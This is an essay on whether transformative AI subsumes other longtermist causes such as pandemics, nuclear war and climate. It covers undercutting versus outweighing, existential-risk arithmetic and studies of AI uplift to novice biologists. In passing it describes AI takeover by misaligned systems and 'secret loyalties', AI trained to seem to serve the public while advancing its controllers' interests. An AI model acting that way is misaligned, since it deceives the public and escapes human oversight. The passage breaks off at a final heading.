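# Does Transformative AI Subsume Every Other Longtermist Cause?

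## What does it mean to say that AI subsumes every other longtermist cause?

Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Longtermists have mostly worked on a handful of large problems: engineered pandemics, nuclear war, climate change, conflict between great powers, the values and institutions that later generations will inherit, and the rules for settling space. Artificial intelligence used to be one more item on that list, but some longtermists now expect AI to reshape the world so thoroughly that every other item becomes a question about how the arrival of AI goes.

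80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on how to do good with their careers, already acts on this idea. In April 2025 it decided to concentrate on the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can). It no longer actively investigates problems unrelated to the effects of advanced AI.

"AI subsumes the other causes" can mean that work on them has become pointless, that AI work is worth more than work on them, or that everyone who works on them now has to plan around AI. Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the rest, and an argument for one often doesn't support the others.

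### The vocabulary

*Introduction to longtermism* bases longtermism on three ideas: future people matter as much as people alive now, there could be an enormous number of them, and what people do today may predictably affect how well future lives go. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) give nearly the same definition in *Essays on Longtermism*, an academic collection. They contrast longtermism, which considers thousands of years or more, with ordinary long-term planning on climate or poverty, which covers decades.

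It is fairly easy to grant that future people matter and that there may be many of them. It is harder to see how we could predictably influence their lives, or why a law or vaccine programme from this decade should make any difference in the year 5000. Longtermists who stress AI answer that if one short period fixes a great deal about everything after it, then improving that period improves the rest as well.

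A cause is a problem area that competes with others for money and effort. Cause prioritization compares these areas by their scope, how neglected they are and how tractable they are. The borders between causes are conventions, though, and in *Cause prio cruxes in 2026?*, Clatterbuck, Moss and colleagues (2025) at the research organisation Rethink Priorities point out that AI fits none of the usual categories (global health, animal welfare and existential risk) in effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out by evidence and argument how to do the most good.

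An existential risk is a risk of extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. A trajectory change is a lasting change in how good the future is, as opposed to whether there is one. In Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, the philosopher William MacAskill puts survival and quality into one simple model. (Forethought is a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI.) The value of the future, V, is the chance of surviving, S, times the value of the future if people do survive, F:

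V = S × F

"Not surviving" here covers extinction and anything else that soon leaves the future with a value near zero. Suppose, for illustration, that S is 0.8 and F is 50 on a scale where 100 is the best achievable future, so V is 40. Halving the risk of catastrophe raises S to 0.9 and V to 45. Raising F from 50 to 56.25 also brings V to 45. People who work on pandemics or nuclear war are mostly trying to raise S, and people who work on values and institutions are mostly trying to raise F.

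A gain in F matters little unless it lasts, so longtermists care about lock-in, in which values, institutions or power become fixed for a very long time. They care about alignment because it affects both factors. Alignment means making AI systems reliably pursue the goals their designers or users intend. The alignment failure that worries longtermists most is AI takeover, in which AI systems with goals of their own take control from humans.

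In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Holden Karnofsky, writing for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or bigger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Luke Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, reports that most people who encounter this definition misunderstand it. People call all sorts of products transformative, but the bar here is far higher because the industrial revolution changed how nearly everyone lived and worked. The definition is also vague. Karnofsky's examples include AI that outperforms people in a wide array of jobs and AI that makes major contributions to science, but *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) observes that it is far from obvious what it would take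 for such advances to cause change on the scale of the industrial revolution.

Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines* (2026), an essay published by Forethought, proposes a more concrete threshold, the point where AI could take over from humanity if it were misaligned, has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the global rate of technological progress. Ord accepts that this boundary is blurry, since people can prepare for it without knowing exactly when they will cross it. He chose it because plans that come to fruition afterwards are likely to be seriously disrupted, so for many purposes people want results sooner.

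The AI transition is the period in which transformative AI arrives and society adjusts to it. Timelines are estimates of when transformative AI will arrive, and they make more sense as ranges than as single dates. Ord's median is 2038, for example, but his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years.

### The causes at stake

Engineered pandemics come first on most longtermist lists after AI. The fear is of pathogens that somebody designs or modifies, and 80,000 Hours has ranked catastrophic pandemics beside AI among its top problems since 2016. It puts yearly spending on preventing engineered pandemics at $1–2 billion, about a 500th of what climate change gets. (Elsewhere, in 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)*, the gap is merely "over 10 times". Both can be true, but nobody should lean hard on the exact size of a neglectedness estimate.)

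Climate change ranks lower on these lists than most outsiders would expect. According to 80,000 Hours, the scientific consensus is that it will do extreme damage but is unlikely to end civilisation.

Nuclear war and great-power conflict overlap so much that many people treat them as one cause. 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* (2025) merged nuclear weapons into great-power conflict because nuclear risk is a major part of the most worrying great-power wars.

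Values and institutions are harder to define as a separate cause. It covers the risk of permanent tyranny, the survival of democracy, and whose interests, including those of animals, later generations will take into account. Space governance has the fewest people working on it and perhaps the most far-reaching effects, because early decisions about who may claim and use space could shape everything that happens there.

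Global health and farm animal welfare also come up throughout this debate. Their supporters mostly care about them for nearer-term reasons, but they make good test cases because the effects of a malaria programme are easier to see than those of an asteroid treaty.

### Undercutting, outweighing and absorbing

Undercutting is the claim that AI makes work on other causes useless, or nearly so. For example, a research programme on removing carbon from the air might be due to produce results around 2060, but transformative AI might arrive in 2040. If the AI is aligned, it may find a better method in a few months. If it is misaligned and takes over, nobody will be left to benefit. And if the world merely changes beyond recognition, the problem may no longer exist in the form the programme was designed to solve.

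A bit of notation helps here. Let q be the chance that transformative AI arrives before a project pays off. Let v be the project's value if AI does not arrive first, and v′ its value if AI does. Then the project's expected value is

(1 − q) × v + q × v′

Full undercutting requires q close to 1 and v′ close to 0. If q is 0.9 and v′ is 0, the carbon programme keeps a tenth of its value. A project that produces its benefits within three years might have a q of 0.05, so it would keep at least 95% of its value even if v′ is 0. Undercutting therefore depends on when each project produces its benefits. Whole causes contain projects of both sorts, so a single verdict on a cause will be wrong about some of them.

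A softer variant treats AI as a reason to discount other causes. The title of *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are* expresses this variant, since pricing something in means adjusting for it, which falls far short of closing the programme. One reader of the Rethink Priorities team's work proposed cutting the expected value of other causes by perhaps 50 to 90%. Hayley Clatterbuck, of that team, agreed that the prospect of AI solving a problem can substantially reduce a project's value, but she rejected any flat rate because AI can also make a problem worse or raise the stakes of decisions that people make now. In the notation, v′ can therefore be larger than v.

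If AI outweighs another cause, such as reducing the risk of nuclear war, work on that cause does as much good as before, but AI work does more. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about 1 in 10 from AI and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear weapons (he has since adjusted the figures slightly). On these estimates, removing a tenth of the nuclear risk lowers total risk by 1 in 10,000, and so does removing a thousandth of the AI risk. Nuclear work therefore does more good only if the same money removes a share of nuclear risk more than a hundred times as large as the share of AI risk it would remove.

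80,000 Hours ranks AI first for reasons of this kind. It thinks the development of AI might be the most consequential event in history, that the worst outcomes could be as severe as extinction and could come soon, and that fewer than 10,000 people work on reducing the risks. The ranking is about where one more person would help most, so it doesn't imply that everyone should work on AI. Returns diminish as a field fills up, and 80,000 Hours thinks that better personal fit can multiply someone's impact a hundredfold, which could be enough to reverse many rankings.

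An exchange between Clatterbuck and a reader shows the difference between undercutting and outweighing. The team had argued against undercutting, and the reader thought this missed the main argument for prioritizing AI. The reader agreed that plenty of other work looks about as valuable as before, but said the main case for AI was always that AI is a big deal, so improving it is worth more. Clatterbuck agreed that undercutting hardly matters to anyone who thinks other projects are always outweighed, but she doubted that they always are. She suggested that some large interventions on factory farming or climate change might have huge effects in areas where AI will not help much, and that AI might make certain other projects considerably more promising than they are now.

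The reader was right, at least as a matter of logic. A project can gain from the arrival of AI and still fall short of the best AI project, so Clatterbuck's examples do not settle the ranking. But they do weaken the assumption that non-AI work has a fixed value for AI work to beat, since the arrival of AI changes the value of both.

AI could subsume the other causes by absorbing them, meaning that they survive but people must rethink them around AI. MacAskill (2025) argues in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* that treating AI as a cause area confuses people. He would rather they saw it as "a certain set of predictions about the world", with consequences for most things anyone might care about. Someone who works on global development and takes those predictions seriously doesn't have to join an alignment team, and can instead ask how to arrange the AI transition so that the poorest people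 share in the gains. *Preparing Effective Altruism for an AI-Transformed World* similarly calls on every cause to build transformative AI into its account of how its work leads to results, without calling on everyone to work on AI safety.

Clatterbuck's biosecurity example shows absorption at the level of a single project. She suggests that making the ingredients for biological weapons harder to buy is a good but not great bet today, because would-be attackers mainly lack knowledge. If AI supplies that knowledge, getting the ingredients becomes the main obstacle, and the same work on supply chains becomes far more valuable.

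Sometimes a whole cause is reframed around AI. 80,000 Hours used to list "risks of stable totalitarianism" among its emerging challenges. In 2025 it wrote a new profile on AI-enabled power grabs, which sits near the top of its list. The concern is still a tyranny that nobody can remove, but the mechanism is now specific to AI. In one scenario, "secret loyalties", AI systems appear to serve the public but have been trained to advance the interests of whoever controls them. The new profile covers much of what political scientists study about how dictatorships last, but not all of it.

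The absorbing claim is the mildest of the three and the hardest to deny for anyone who expects transformative AI. Not everyone does. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that the view that AI may affect everything is controversial, and that progress might plateau. The absorbing claim also doesn't settle where additional money should go. Absorbing and undercutting can't both be true of the same project, since AI can't both wipe out a project's value and increase it. Outweighing is compatible with either.

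### The argument, premise by premise

The boldest form of the claim rests on an argument with three premises. The version here follows Clatterbuck and her colleagues, who reconstructed the argument to criticise it.

1. The value of the long-run future passes through the AI transition, and other causes have no significant effect on it by any other route.
2. If so, the only work that matters for the long-run future is work that makes the AI transition go better.
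3. The only work that makes the AI transition go better is direct work on AI, such as alignment and AI safety.

Therefore the only work that matters for the long-run future is direct work on AI.

The conclusion follows. But the critics admit that this wording is stronger than what many people believe, since someone can think AI work is the most important work without thinking the rest is useless. The conclusion's strength depends on what "matters" means (the critics' own version uses "effective", which is ambiguous in the same way). If work matters whenever it has any effect worth mentioning, the conclusion is undercutting. If work matters only when it is the best use of the next dollar, the conclusion is outweighing, which needs only the weaker premises that most of the value passes through the transition and that direct AI work improves the transition more per dollar than anything else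 does. A few exceptions to the strong premises refute undercutting but do little to weaken outweighing.

Premise 1 combines two claims, that transformative AI will come and that its effects will reach so far that they mediate or cancel the effects of everything else. Mediating an effect is very different from cancelling it. Suppose the United States and China sign an arms treaty. If the treaty calms their rivalry while both are building powerful AI, then AI mediates the treaty's effect on the long-run future, which may be enormous. If AI overturns the military balance and both sides tear the treaty up, AI cancels its effect. Other work can therefore still be valuable if AI is a bottleneck, though people often speak as if it couldn't be, because a small push at a bottleneck can have a large effect.

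As a diagram in words, the picture is:

work on a cause → the AI transition → long-run value

Premise 3 amounts to saying that work on any cause except AI itself makes no difference to how the AI transition goes, which is hard to believe. People who build pathogen surveillance and the international cooperation behind it also build expertise that could be useful in an AI crisis. Governments that are not on the edge of war have more room to agree on limits on AI. What people value affects what they ask AI systems to do, and what they write ends up in the training data. The critics at Rethink Priorities say that these mechanisms need more work to establish, and they do not claim that biosecurity or climate policy would be the most effective way to improve the transition. They need only the weaker claim that such work contributes, which, if true, refutes premise 3 in its strict form.

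The link between the AI transition and long-run value breaks if the transition has no lasting effects, or if there is no single transition. In 1951 Bertrand Russell wrote that, barring something unforeseeable, the century would end in one of three ways: the end of human life, a collapse into barbarism, or a single world government with a monopoly on the major weapons of war. None of them happened. Nuclear weapons changed a great deal, but conventional arms, diplomacy and international agreements from before the bomb still mattered. The comparison is limited, because a bomb does one thing and transformative AI would by definition change how most things get done. Still, even a thinker as able as Russell wrongly assumed that one technology would lead the whole world to one of a few outcomes by a certain date. AI may also arrive as many separate changes, at different speeds in different places.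 A study of how to build clinics in a poor country is probably wasted if AI transforms that country's health system next year, but it could be extremely useful if the change takes twenty years to get there.

The diagram also omits any arrow that runs from a cause straight to long-run value without passing through AI. Under premise 1, no such arrow matters much, though at least one exists in principle. An engineered pandemic that killed everyone before transformative AI arrived would decide the long-run future without any AI transition. How much this counts against premise 1 depends on how likely such a catastrophe is and how long transformative AI takes to arrive.

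### What counts as AI work

Premise 3 and the conclusion both refer to direct work on AI, a phrase people use loosely. On a broad reading, it covers any work that makes the AI transition go better, which makes premise 3 true by definition. An animal advocate who gets humane writing into training data, or who changes the minds of people who will one day instruct AI systems, is then doing AI work. So is a team that keeps dangerous pathogens out of the wrong hands. The conclusion becomes that longtermists should do whatever improves the AI transition, which is nearly trivial. It still depends on premise 1 and counts against projects that have no bearing on the transition, but hardly anyone would have to change jobs and few funders would change their budgets because of it.

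On a narrow reading, AI work means technical alignment research, testing AI systems and writing policy for them. The claim that AI subsumes every other longtermist cause is then bold, because it implies that a funder should close a programme that monitors sales of weapon ingredients and hire alignment researchers with the money. The funder would have to believe that controlling those ingredients does nothing for the AI transition, and Clatterbuck's example suggests that it helps.

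Someone who confuses these readings might agree that the AI transition will decide the future, counting wars, laws, elections and changes in what people care about as part of that transition, and then find that she has apparently agreed to fund only alignment. The confusion is easy because the organisations involved keep changing how they use the terms. For years, 80,000 Hours wrote about AI mainly in terms of systems whose goals conflict with human interests. Its list of AI-related problems now includes the moral status of digital minds, the gradual loss of human control to AI through competition, and concentrations of power among humans.

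The broad reading can also be abused by relabelling existing work. A third reader worried to Clatterbuck that people ask whether AI makes their current work useless, find that it does not, then tweak the project a little and carry on. The reader thought they should ask whether, given their values, they could do something with far more impact, and would be surprised if the top causes for a world with short timelines closely matched those for a world with long ones. Clatterbuck accepted that her team, in calling out one mistake, risked encouraging the opposite one. She also granted that they had not worked out which causes stay important if timelines are short.

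How causes are labelled can affect their funding. Another reader told Clatterbuck that AI could itself raise the risk of nuclear war and pandemics, so the case for funding work on them remains strong, but that funding for existential risks other than AI had fallen dramatically. Clatterbuck did not vouch for the funding trend, but she saw how it could happen. If funders put AI in one category with the other existential risks and hold that category's total steady, every extra dollar for AI comes out of work on pandemics or nuclear war, while global health, in its own category, loses nothing. A biosecurity programme would then shrink because of its category, however much it might have done for the AI transition.

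## Does AI decide how much it is worth to reduce pandemic, nuclear and climate risk?

Work that stops a pandemic from killing everyone before transformative AI arrives affects the far future directly, rather than by changing how AI goes. To a lesser degree, so does work on nuclear war and climate change. The value of all this work still depends on how soon AI arrives, how likely people are to survive its arrival, and how dangerous the world remains afterwards.

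### State risks and step risks

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), distinguishes state risks, which grow with the time people spend in some condition, from step risks, which people run once, in passing from one condition to another. Asteroids are a state risk because, as EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* explains, one is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029 if nobody can deflect them. The usual example of a step risk is the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms the best human minds in practically every field. Every extra year under a state risk adds danger, which is a reason to end it early, but a step risk gives no general reason to hurry or wait.

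Bostrom thinks a superintelligence with good goals would end many other risks. It could defend people against asteroids, supervolcanoes and natural pandemics, or help them settle space so that no single disaster could kill everyone. It would also make fewer mistakes with dangerous technology than people. The order in which technologies arrive therefore matters. If advanced nanotechnology comes first, people have to survive both it and superintelligence, whereas a superintelligence that comes first and goes well can help them handle nanotechnology.

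This can sound like a reason to build AI quickly. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, concluded that people would minimise overall risk by building superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". His later book, *Superintelligence*, is warier and argues that faster progress in computer hardware is probably bad. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading-group notes on the chapter, a big reason is that Bostrom judged the state risks of the world before AI to be low compared with the step risk of AI itself.

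In those notes Kenzi Amodei questions that judgement. Astronomers can detect about 10²² stars, yet nobody has seen a sign of another civilisation, so some step between a bare star and a civilisation that spreads through space must be extremely hard. If that step is still ahead of us, it probably isn't AI takeover, because an AI that took over and spread through space would be as visible as the people it replaced. The danger would then have to come from something else, most likely before AI. The argument doesn't apply if the hard step is behind us, for example because life almost never starts. One commenter added that the known risks don't look nearly deadly enough to stop almost every civilisation, which is some evidence that the hard step is in the past. These arguments are weak grounds for changing a budget.

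*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) turned Bostrom's comparison into a simple model. It assumed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would lower that chance by about 1 percentage point. Delaying superintelligence by a year would therefore remove about 1 point of AI risk, while adding only 0.0001 points of risk from natural disasters and, on Ord's estimates, about 0.001 points each from nuclear war and climate change. The assumptions were rough guesses based on forecasts made when AI could do far less, so the model is now mainly of historical interest.

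Its method is still useful. Someone who wants to minimise total risk should favour delaying AI as long as another year of preparation removes more AI risk than the wait adds in other risks. Engineered pandemics are the strongest argument against delay. At Ord's 2020 estimate of 1 in 30 per century, they would add about 0.03 percentage points of risk a year, so delay would still be better unless a year of alignment research removed less than that.

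Engineered pandemics may not be a state risk. In the 2022 model, synthetic biology is a step risk, a spike of danger that comes with a new technology. If that is right, the danger may pass before AI arrives, and the length of the wait matters less than which technology comes first. But the ability to make a pathogen spreads over years, and the danger lasts as long as many people have that ability and nobody has good defences. That looks more like a state risk that begins at some date and continues, so the example below treats it as one.

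### How much the wait matters

The numbers in this example are illustrative and are based on Ord's 2020 estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century, 1 in 30 from pandemics and 1 in 10 from unaligned AI. It assumes that pandemic risk is spread evenly over the century, that all the AI risk comes at the moment AI arrives, and that AI ends the pandemic risk if people survive its arrival.

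If AI arrives in 10 years, the pandemic risk before then is about 0.34%, and halving it removes 0.17 points. The 10% risk from AI would remain, so the chance of surviving both rises by about 0.15 points. If AI arrives in 50 years, halving the pandemic risk raises that chance by 0.76 points. Halving the AI risk raises it by about 5 points in both cases.

| Years until AI arrives | Gain from halving pandemic risk until then | Gain from halving AI risk |
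|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.15 points | 4.98 points |
| 50 | 0.76 points | 4.92 points |
| 100 | 1.50 points | 4.83 points |

On these numbers, a funder who expects AI in 10 years should prefer pandemic work only if the same money would remove at least 33 times as large a share of pandemic risk as of AI risk. If the funder expects AI in 50 years, the threshold falls to about 6.5. The expected wait for AI therefore greatly changes the value of pandemic work but doesn't eliminate it, so in the previous section's terms, AI outweighs pandemic work without undercutting it. The table also leaves out the benefits of pandemic work to people alive now. Covid came nowhere near being an existential risk, but it may have killed more than 25 million people.

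The ranking depends on the risk estimates and on how long the reduction lasts. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's warning that his figures are meant to show only "the right order of magnitude". If the pandemic risk is ten times higher than he thought, halving it for 10 years adds about 1.8 points, still less than the 5 points from halving his estimate of the AI risk. If the AI risk is ten times lower, at 1%, halving it adds only about 0.5 points, while halving the original pandemic risk for 50 years adds 0.83. Someone who thinks AI is far off and fairly safe should therefore put pandemics first.

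In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord said which way his estimates of existential risk had moved, but gave no new numbers because the old ones were rounded and none had moved far. Climate risk had fallen. The world is no longer on the worst of the standard emissions paths, and climate scientists now put the likely warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide at 2.5–4°C, a narrower range than the earlier 1.5–4.5°C. The extreme cases that account for most of the existential risk have therefore become less likely.

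Nuclear risk had risen. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had brought nuclear powers closer to war, and the last major arms treaty between the United States and Russia was due to expire in early 2026. The MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, had stopped funding it. Ord saw many changes in pandemic and AI risk but no clear direction.

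Even after that shift, reducing the risk from nuclear war or climate change adds little in the direct calculation. If each risk is 1 in 1,000 per century, halving either one for the 10 years before AI adds about 0.0045 percentage points, roughly a thousandth of what halving the AI risk adds. Ord's estimate for nuclear war was low because he knew of no scientific pathway by which a war with current arsenals would kill everyone, but he expects arsenals to grow, perhaps by a lot.

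### How separate risks combine

The chance of surviving several independent risks is the product of the chances of surviving each one. Suppose, to take an extreme case, that the pandemic risk is 10% and the AI risk is 90%. The chance of surviving both is 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%. Removing the pandemic risk entirely raises it to 10%, a gain of 1 point. Removing the AI risk raises it to 90%, a gain of 81 points. In general, if a and b are two independent risks, removing a adds

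a × (1 − b)

to the chance of survival.

The gain from pandemic work therefore shrinks as AI risk grows. This weakens the longtermist case for pandemic funding for anyone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone, because on their view most of the people the funding saves will die anyway. Ord's 10% estimate of AI risk reduces the value of pandemic work by only a tenth, while an estimate of 90% reduces it by nine tenths. The formula also applies in the other direction, but a pandemic risk of 1 in 30 lowers the value of AI work by only about 3%.

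In the extreme case, removing both risks adds 91 points, while the gains from removing each one alone sum to 82. Reducing either risk makes reducing the other more valuable, so a good plan for AI is a reason to care more about surviving until AI arrives.

The formula assumes that the risks don't affect each other, and for war this is probably false. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* lists war among the things that could raise AI risk. Governments that fear each other have less reason to slow AI development or share safety research. If easing a nuclear rivalry lowered AI risk from 10% to 9.9%, the gain would be 0.1 percentage points, more than 20 times the direct gain from halving nuclear risk for 10 years. Nobody has measured such an effect, and it could be much smaller. But if it is anywhere near this size, the longtermist case for nuclear work rests mostly on how the work affects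 AI risk.

### Why risk has to fall later

The value of a higher chance of survival depends on the value of the future it leads to. Longtermists often say the future is so big that even a tiny reduction in existential risk is worth more than almost anything else. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that this doesn't follow if existential risk is high, and that high risk makes the case weaker.

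He starts from a model that he credits to Ord. Every century of human existence has the same value v, every century carries the same existential risk r, and every existential catastrophe is an extinction. The expected value of the future is then

V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

With r at 20%, the whole future is worth four centuries like this one. With r at 0.1%, it is worth nearly a thousand.

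Now suppose that someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later centuries as they were. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Surviving is worth v for this century plus v(1 − r)/r for the centuries after it, which adds up to v/r. The gain is therefore

f × r × v/r = fv

Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life whether the risk is 20% or 2%, because a higher risk makes the cut bigger and the future shorter in the same proportion. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth only one century, which is a lot but not astronomical. A project that lowers the risk by a trillionth gains a trillionth of a century, and lifting a few people out of poverty might be worth more.

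Thorstad then tries to rescue the astronomical value of reducing existential risk. If the value of each century grows linearly, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is worth half as much as the present century. If value grows with the square of time, the same cut is worth 4.5 times as much as the present century. Cutting the risk in every future century by a tenth, which nobody knows how to do, is worth five ninths as much as the present century at the same level of risk. These values become very large only when the risk is low to begin with, whereas people who worry about existential risk believe it is high.

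The rescue that works is the time of perils, the hypothesis that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if we survive. Let the dangerous period last N centuries at risk r, and let the risk afterwards be p per century for good. The value of a safe world is then V_safe = v(1 − p)/p, and a cut of f in this century's risk is worth

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N − 1) × V_safe

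The first term is always worth less than one century, so any astronomical value has to come from the second, which is the extra chance of reaching the safe world multiplied by that world's value. The table shows the value of cutting a 20% risk by a tenth, measured in centuries like this one.

| Risk per century after the perils | Perils last 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
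| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The dangerous period has to be short, and the risk after it has to be very low. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% daily chance of dying. One faces it for a weekend and should do a lot to stay alive, because a long life may follow. The other faces it for a year, will almost certainly die anyway, and is better off enjoying the time left.

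Thorstad's argument affects pandemic work as much as AI work, because any project that raises the chance of surviving this century gets its astronomical value from the same safe world afterward. The argument therefore bears on whether either cause beats global health by the enormous margin that longtermists often claim, but it can't change how the two rank against each other.

Thorstad considers whether growing wisdom could make the risk fall, but finds no change strong enough. Uniting the largest countries, for example, would make each care about at most 20 times as many people as it does now, far short of what the argument needs. He also considers whether richer societies will spend so much on safety that risk falls towards zero. He objects that the economic model behind this hope treats consumption as the source of risk, while the main dangers come from new technology. Settling other planets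 would protect people from asteroids, but Ord estimates all natural risk at 1 in 10,000 for the next century, against 1 in 6 for existential risk as a whole. A Mars colony would offer little protection against a misaligned AI or an engineered pathogen that could also reach Mars.

AI is one of the leading candidates for ending the period of high existential risk, but Thorstad doesn't assess it. In a footnote, he mentions Bostrom's idea that AI might put civilisation under a single entity able to manage existential risks, then sets it aside because it raises too many questions for one paper. The omission matters because if AI ended the dangerous period within this century and left a risk of 0.1% per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth would be worth about 20 centuries, compared with a tenth of a century under the constant-risk model.

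AI can affect the value of pandemic work even when the pandemic has nothing to do with AI. A longtermist who funds air filters because they help humanity reach a vast, safe future needs to explain how the world becomes safe, and the most popular explanation is that aligned AI makes it safe. Anyone who rejects that explanation needs another one, or has to justify the air filters by their benefits over the next few centuries.

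### How much the AI version assumes

Bernard's (2023) Rethink Priorities report, *Charting the precipice*, examines the version that Thorstad set aside. In this version, existential risk is high mainly because of unaligned AI, and aligned AI will bring it down and keep it down, allowing a very long and valuable future. Bernard breaks this into 18 premises and finds some reason to doubt each one.

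The conditions most relevant to pandemics and war concern what happens after AI is successfully aligned. The AI has to be capable enough to handle the other risks, including any pathogens that are much easier to release than to stop. It also has to prevent anyone from building a misaligned rival, stay aligned indefinitely, stay out of the hands of people who would misuse it, and leave no unknown danger that could end civilisation later. Bernard suspects that great-power war will be harder to prevent than natural disasters, because AI may speed up arms races.

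To illustrate how doubts add up, Bernard supposes that all 18 premises are necessary and independent, and that each has a 50% chance of being true. The conclusion then has a 0.00038% chance of being true, or 0.56% if each premise has a 75% chance. Bernard admits that necessity and independence are not safe assumptions. Many of the premises are correlated, since an AI that can stop pandemics can probably also stop a misaligned rival, and some may not be needed at all. Some also look more likely than they did in 2023. One premise is that developers will be able to build capable AI agents that plan, and current models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

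The premises about permanence are still hard to assess. The claim that AI can keep the world safe for thousands of centuries is stronger than the claim that it can cure diseases, and nobody has tested anything like it. But a small probability may be enough for the argument. If there is a 1% chance that AI ends the perils this century and leaves a risk of 0.01% per century, cutting a risk from 20% to 18% is worth about two centuries, some 20 times what the constant-risk model gives. Almost all of that value comes from the 1% chance. Some people are willing to act on unlikely but enormous payoffs, while others think a decision rule that lets such payoffs outweigh everything else is mistaken.

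### AI can also make these risks bigger

AI that falls far short of superintelligence can also raise other risks in the meantime. The analysis above leaves this out because it treats AI as ending other risks, or killing everyone, on the day it arrives. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that destabilising advances in AI could raise the odds of great-power conflict, and that widely available, capable AI hackers and virologists would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe. They expect states to deter one another from seeking a dominant lead in AI by threatening to sabotage any project that tries. Even if that keeps the peace, it gives nuclear powers a new reason to attack one another's facilities. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from Forethought, lists bioweapons, drone swarms and nanotechnology among the dangers that very fast AI progress could bring.

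Ord made a similar point about pandemics in 2024. Very few people want to cause one, but if AI teaches more people the necessary skills, it becomes more likely that one of them will want to. He saw this as speeding up an existing trend, because new biological techniques were already spreading to people with less training.

The best direct evidence on whether AI teaches those skills comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, who spent eight weeks in a real laboratory in summer 2025. Each worked alone on tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, while the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers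 that usually block dangerous requests.

Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) finished the core tasks, which is not a meaningful difference. AI users did somewhat better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, though that gap narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. They also got further through the procedures, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

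The trial was too small for tasks this hard. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but at the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The participants also didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and the tasks were separate exercises instead of one continuous project. So the result doesn't rule out a modest boost from AI, and it doesn't estimate the worst case. The models tested are also well over a year old, and both models and people's skill at using them have improved since.

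Tests on computers are less reassuring. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with AI beat novices who had only the internet on tasks relevant to biosecurity, and even beat experts. The two studies suggest that AI has lowered the knowledge barrier much more than the hands-on skill barrier. This complicates Clatterbuck's example from the previous section, in which AI supplies the missing knowledge and access to ingredients becomes the main obstacle. At least in mid-2025, novices who had both the knowledge and the ingredients usually failed.

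If we crudely assume that pandemic risk rises in proportion to the trial's estimated boost, a boost of 1.4 times would raise the value of halving pandemic risk over the earlier example's 10-year wait from 0.15 points to 0.21. The top of the plausible range would raise it to 0.40. If AI made the risk ten times higher, the 10-year wait would carry as much pandemic risk as Ord estimates for a whole century, and halving it would add 1.5 points. AI makes pandemic work more valuable in each case, but halving the AI risk itself still adds more.

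Adding all the effects of AI to Ord's 1 in 30 may also count some of the risk twice, because his estimate was for the whole century and already allowed for some spread of biological skill.

An AI-assisted pandemic could count as an AI problem or a pandemic problem, and the choice can affect where money goes. Ord's 1 in 10 estimate is for unaligned AI, so an attack by a terrorist who uses an obedient AI model to make a virus falls under his pandemic estimate. But both fields have ways to stop such an attack. Only AI companies and those who oversee them can do the AI work, which includes filtering what AI models will explain and testing what novices can do with them. Pandemic work includes air filtration, germicidal ultraviolet light and sequencing that spots new pathogens in waste water. Ord likes these measures because they work against a wide range of pathogens, natural or engineered, so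 they work whether or not AI helped make the pathogen.

It makes sense to fund work on pandemic, nuclear and climate risk according to the harm it prevents, whatever the work is called. AI becoming the main danger would therefore not justify cutting pandemic funding. If AI is making pandemics more likely, people who build pandemic defences are working on one of the harms of AI.

### Would extinction be final?

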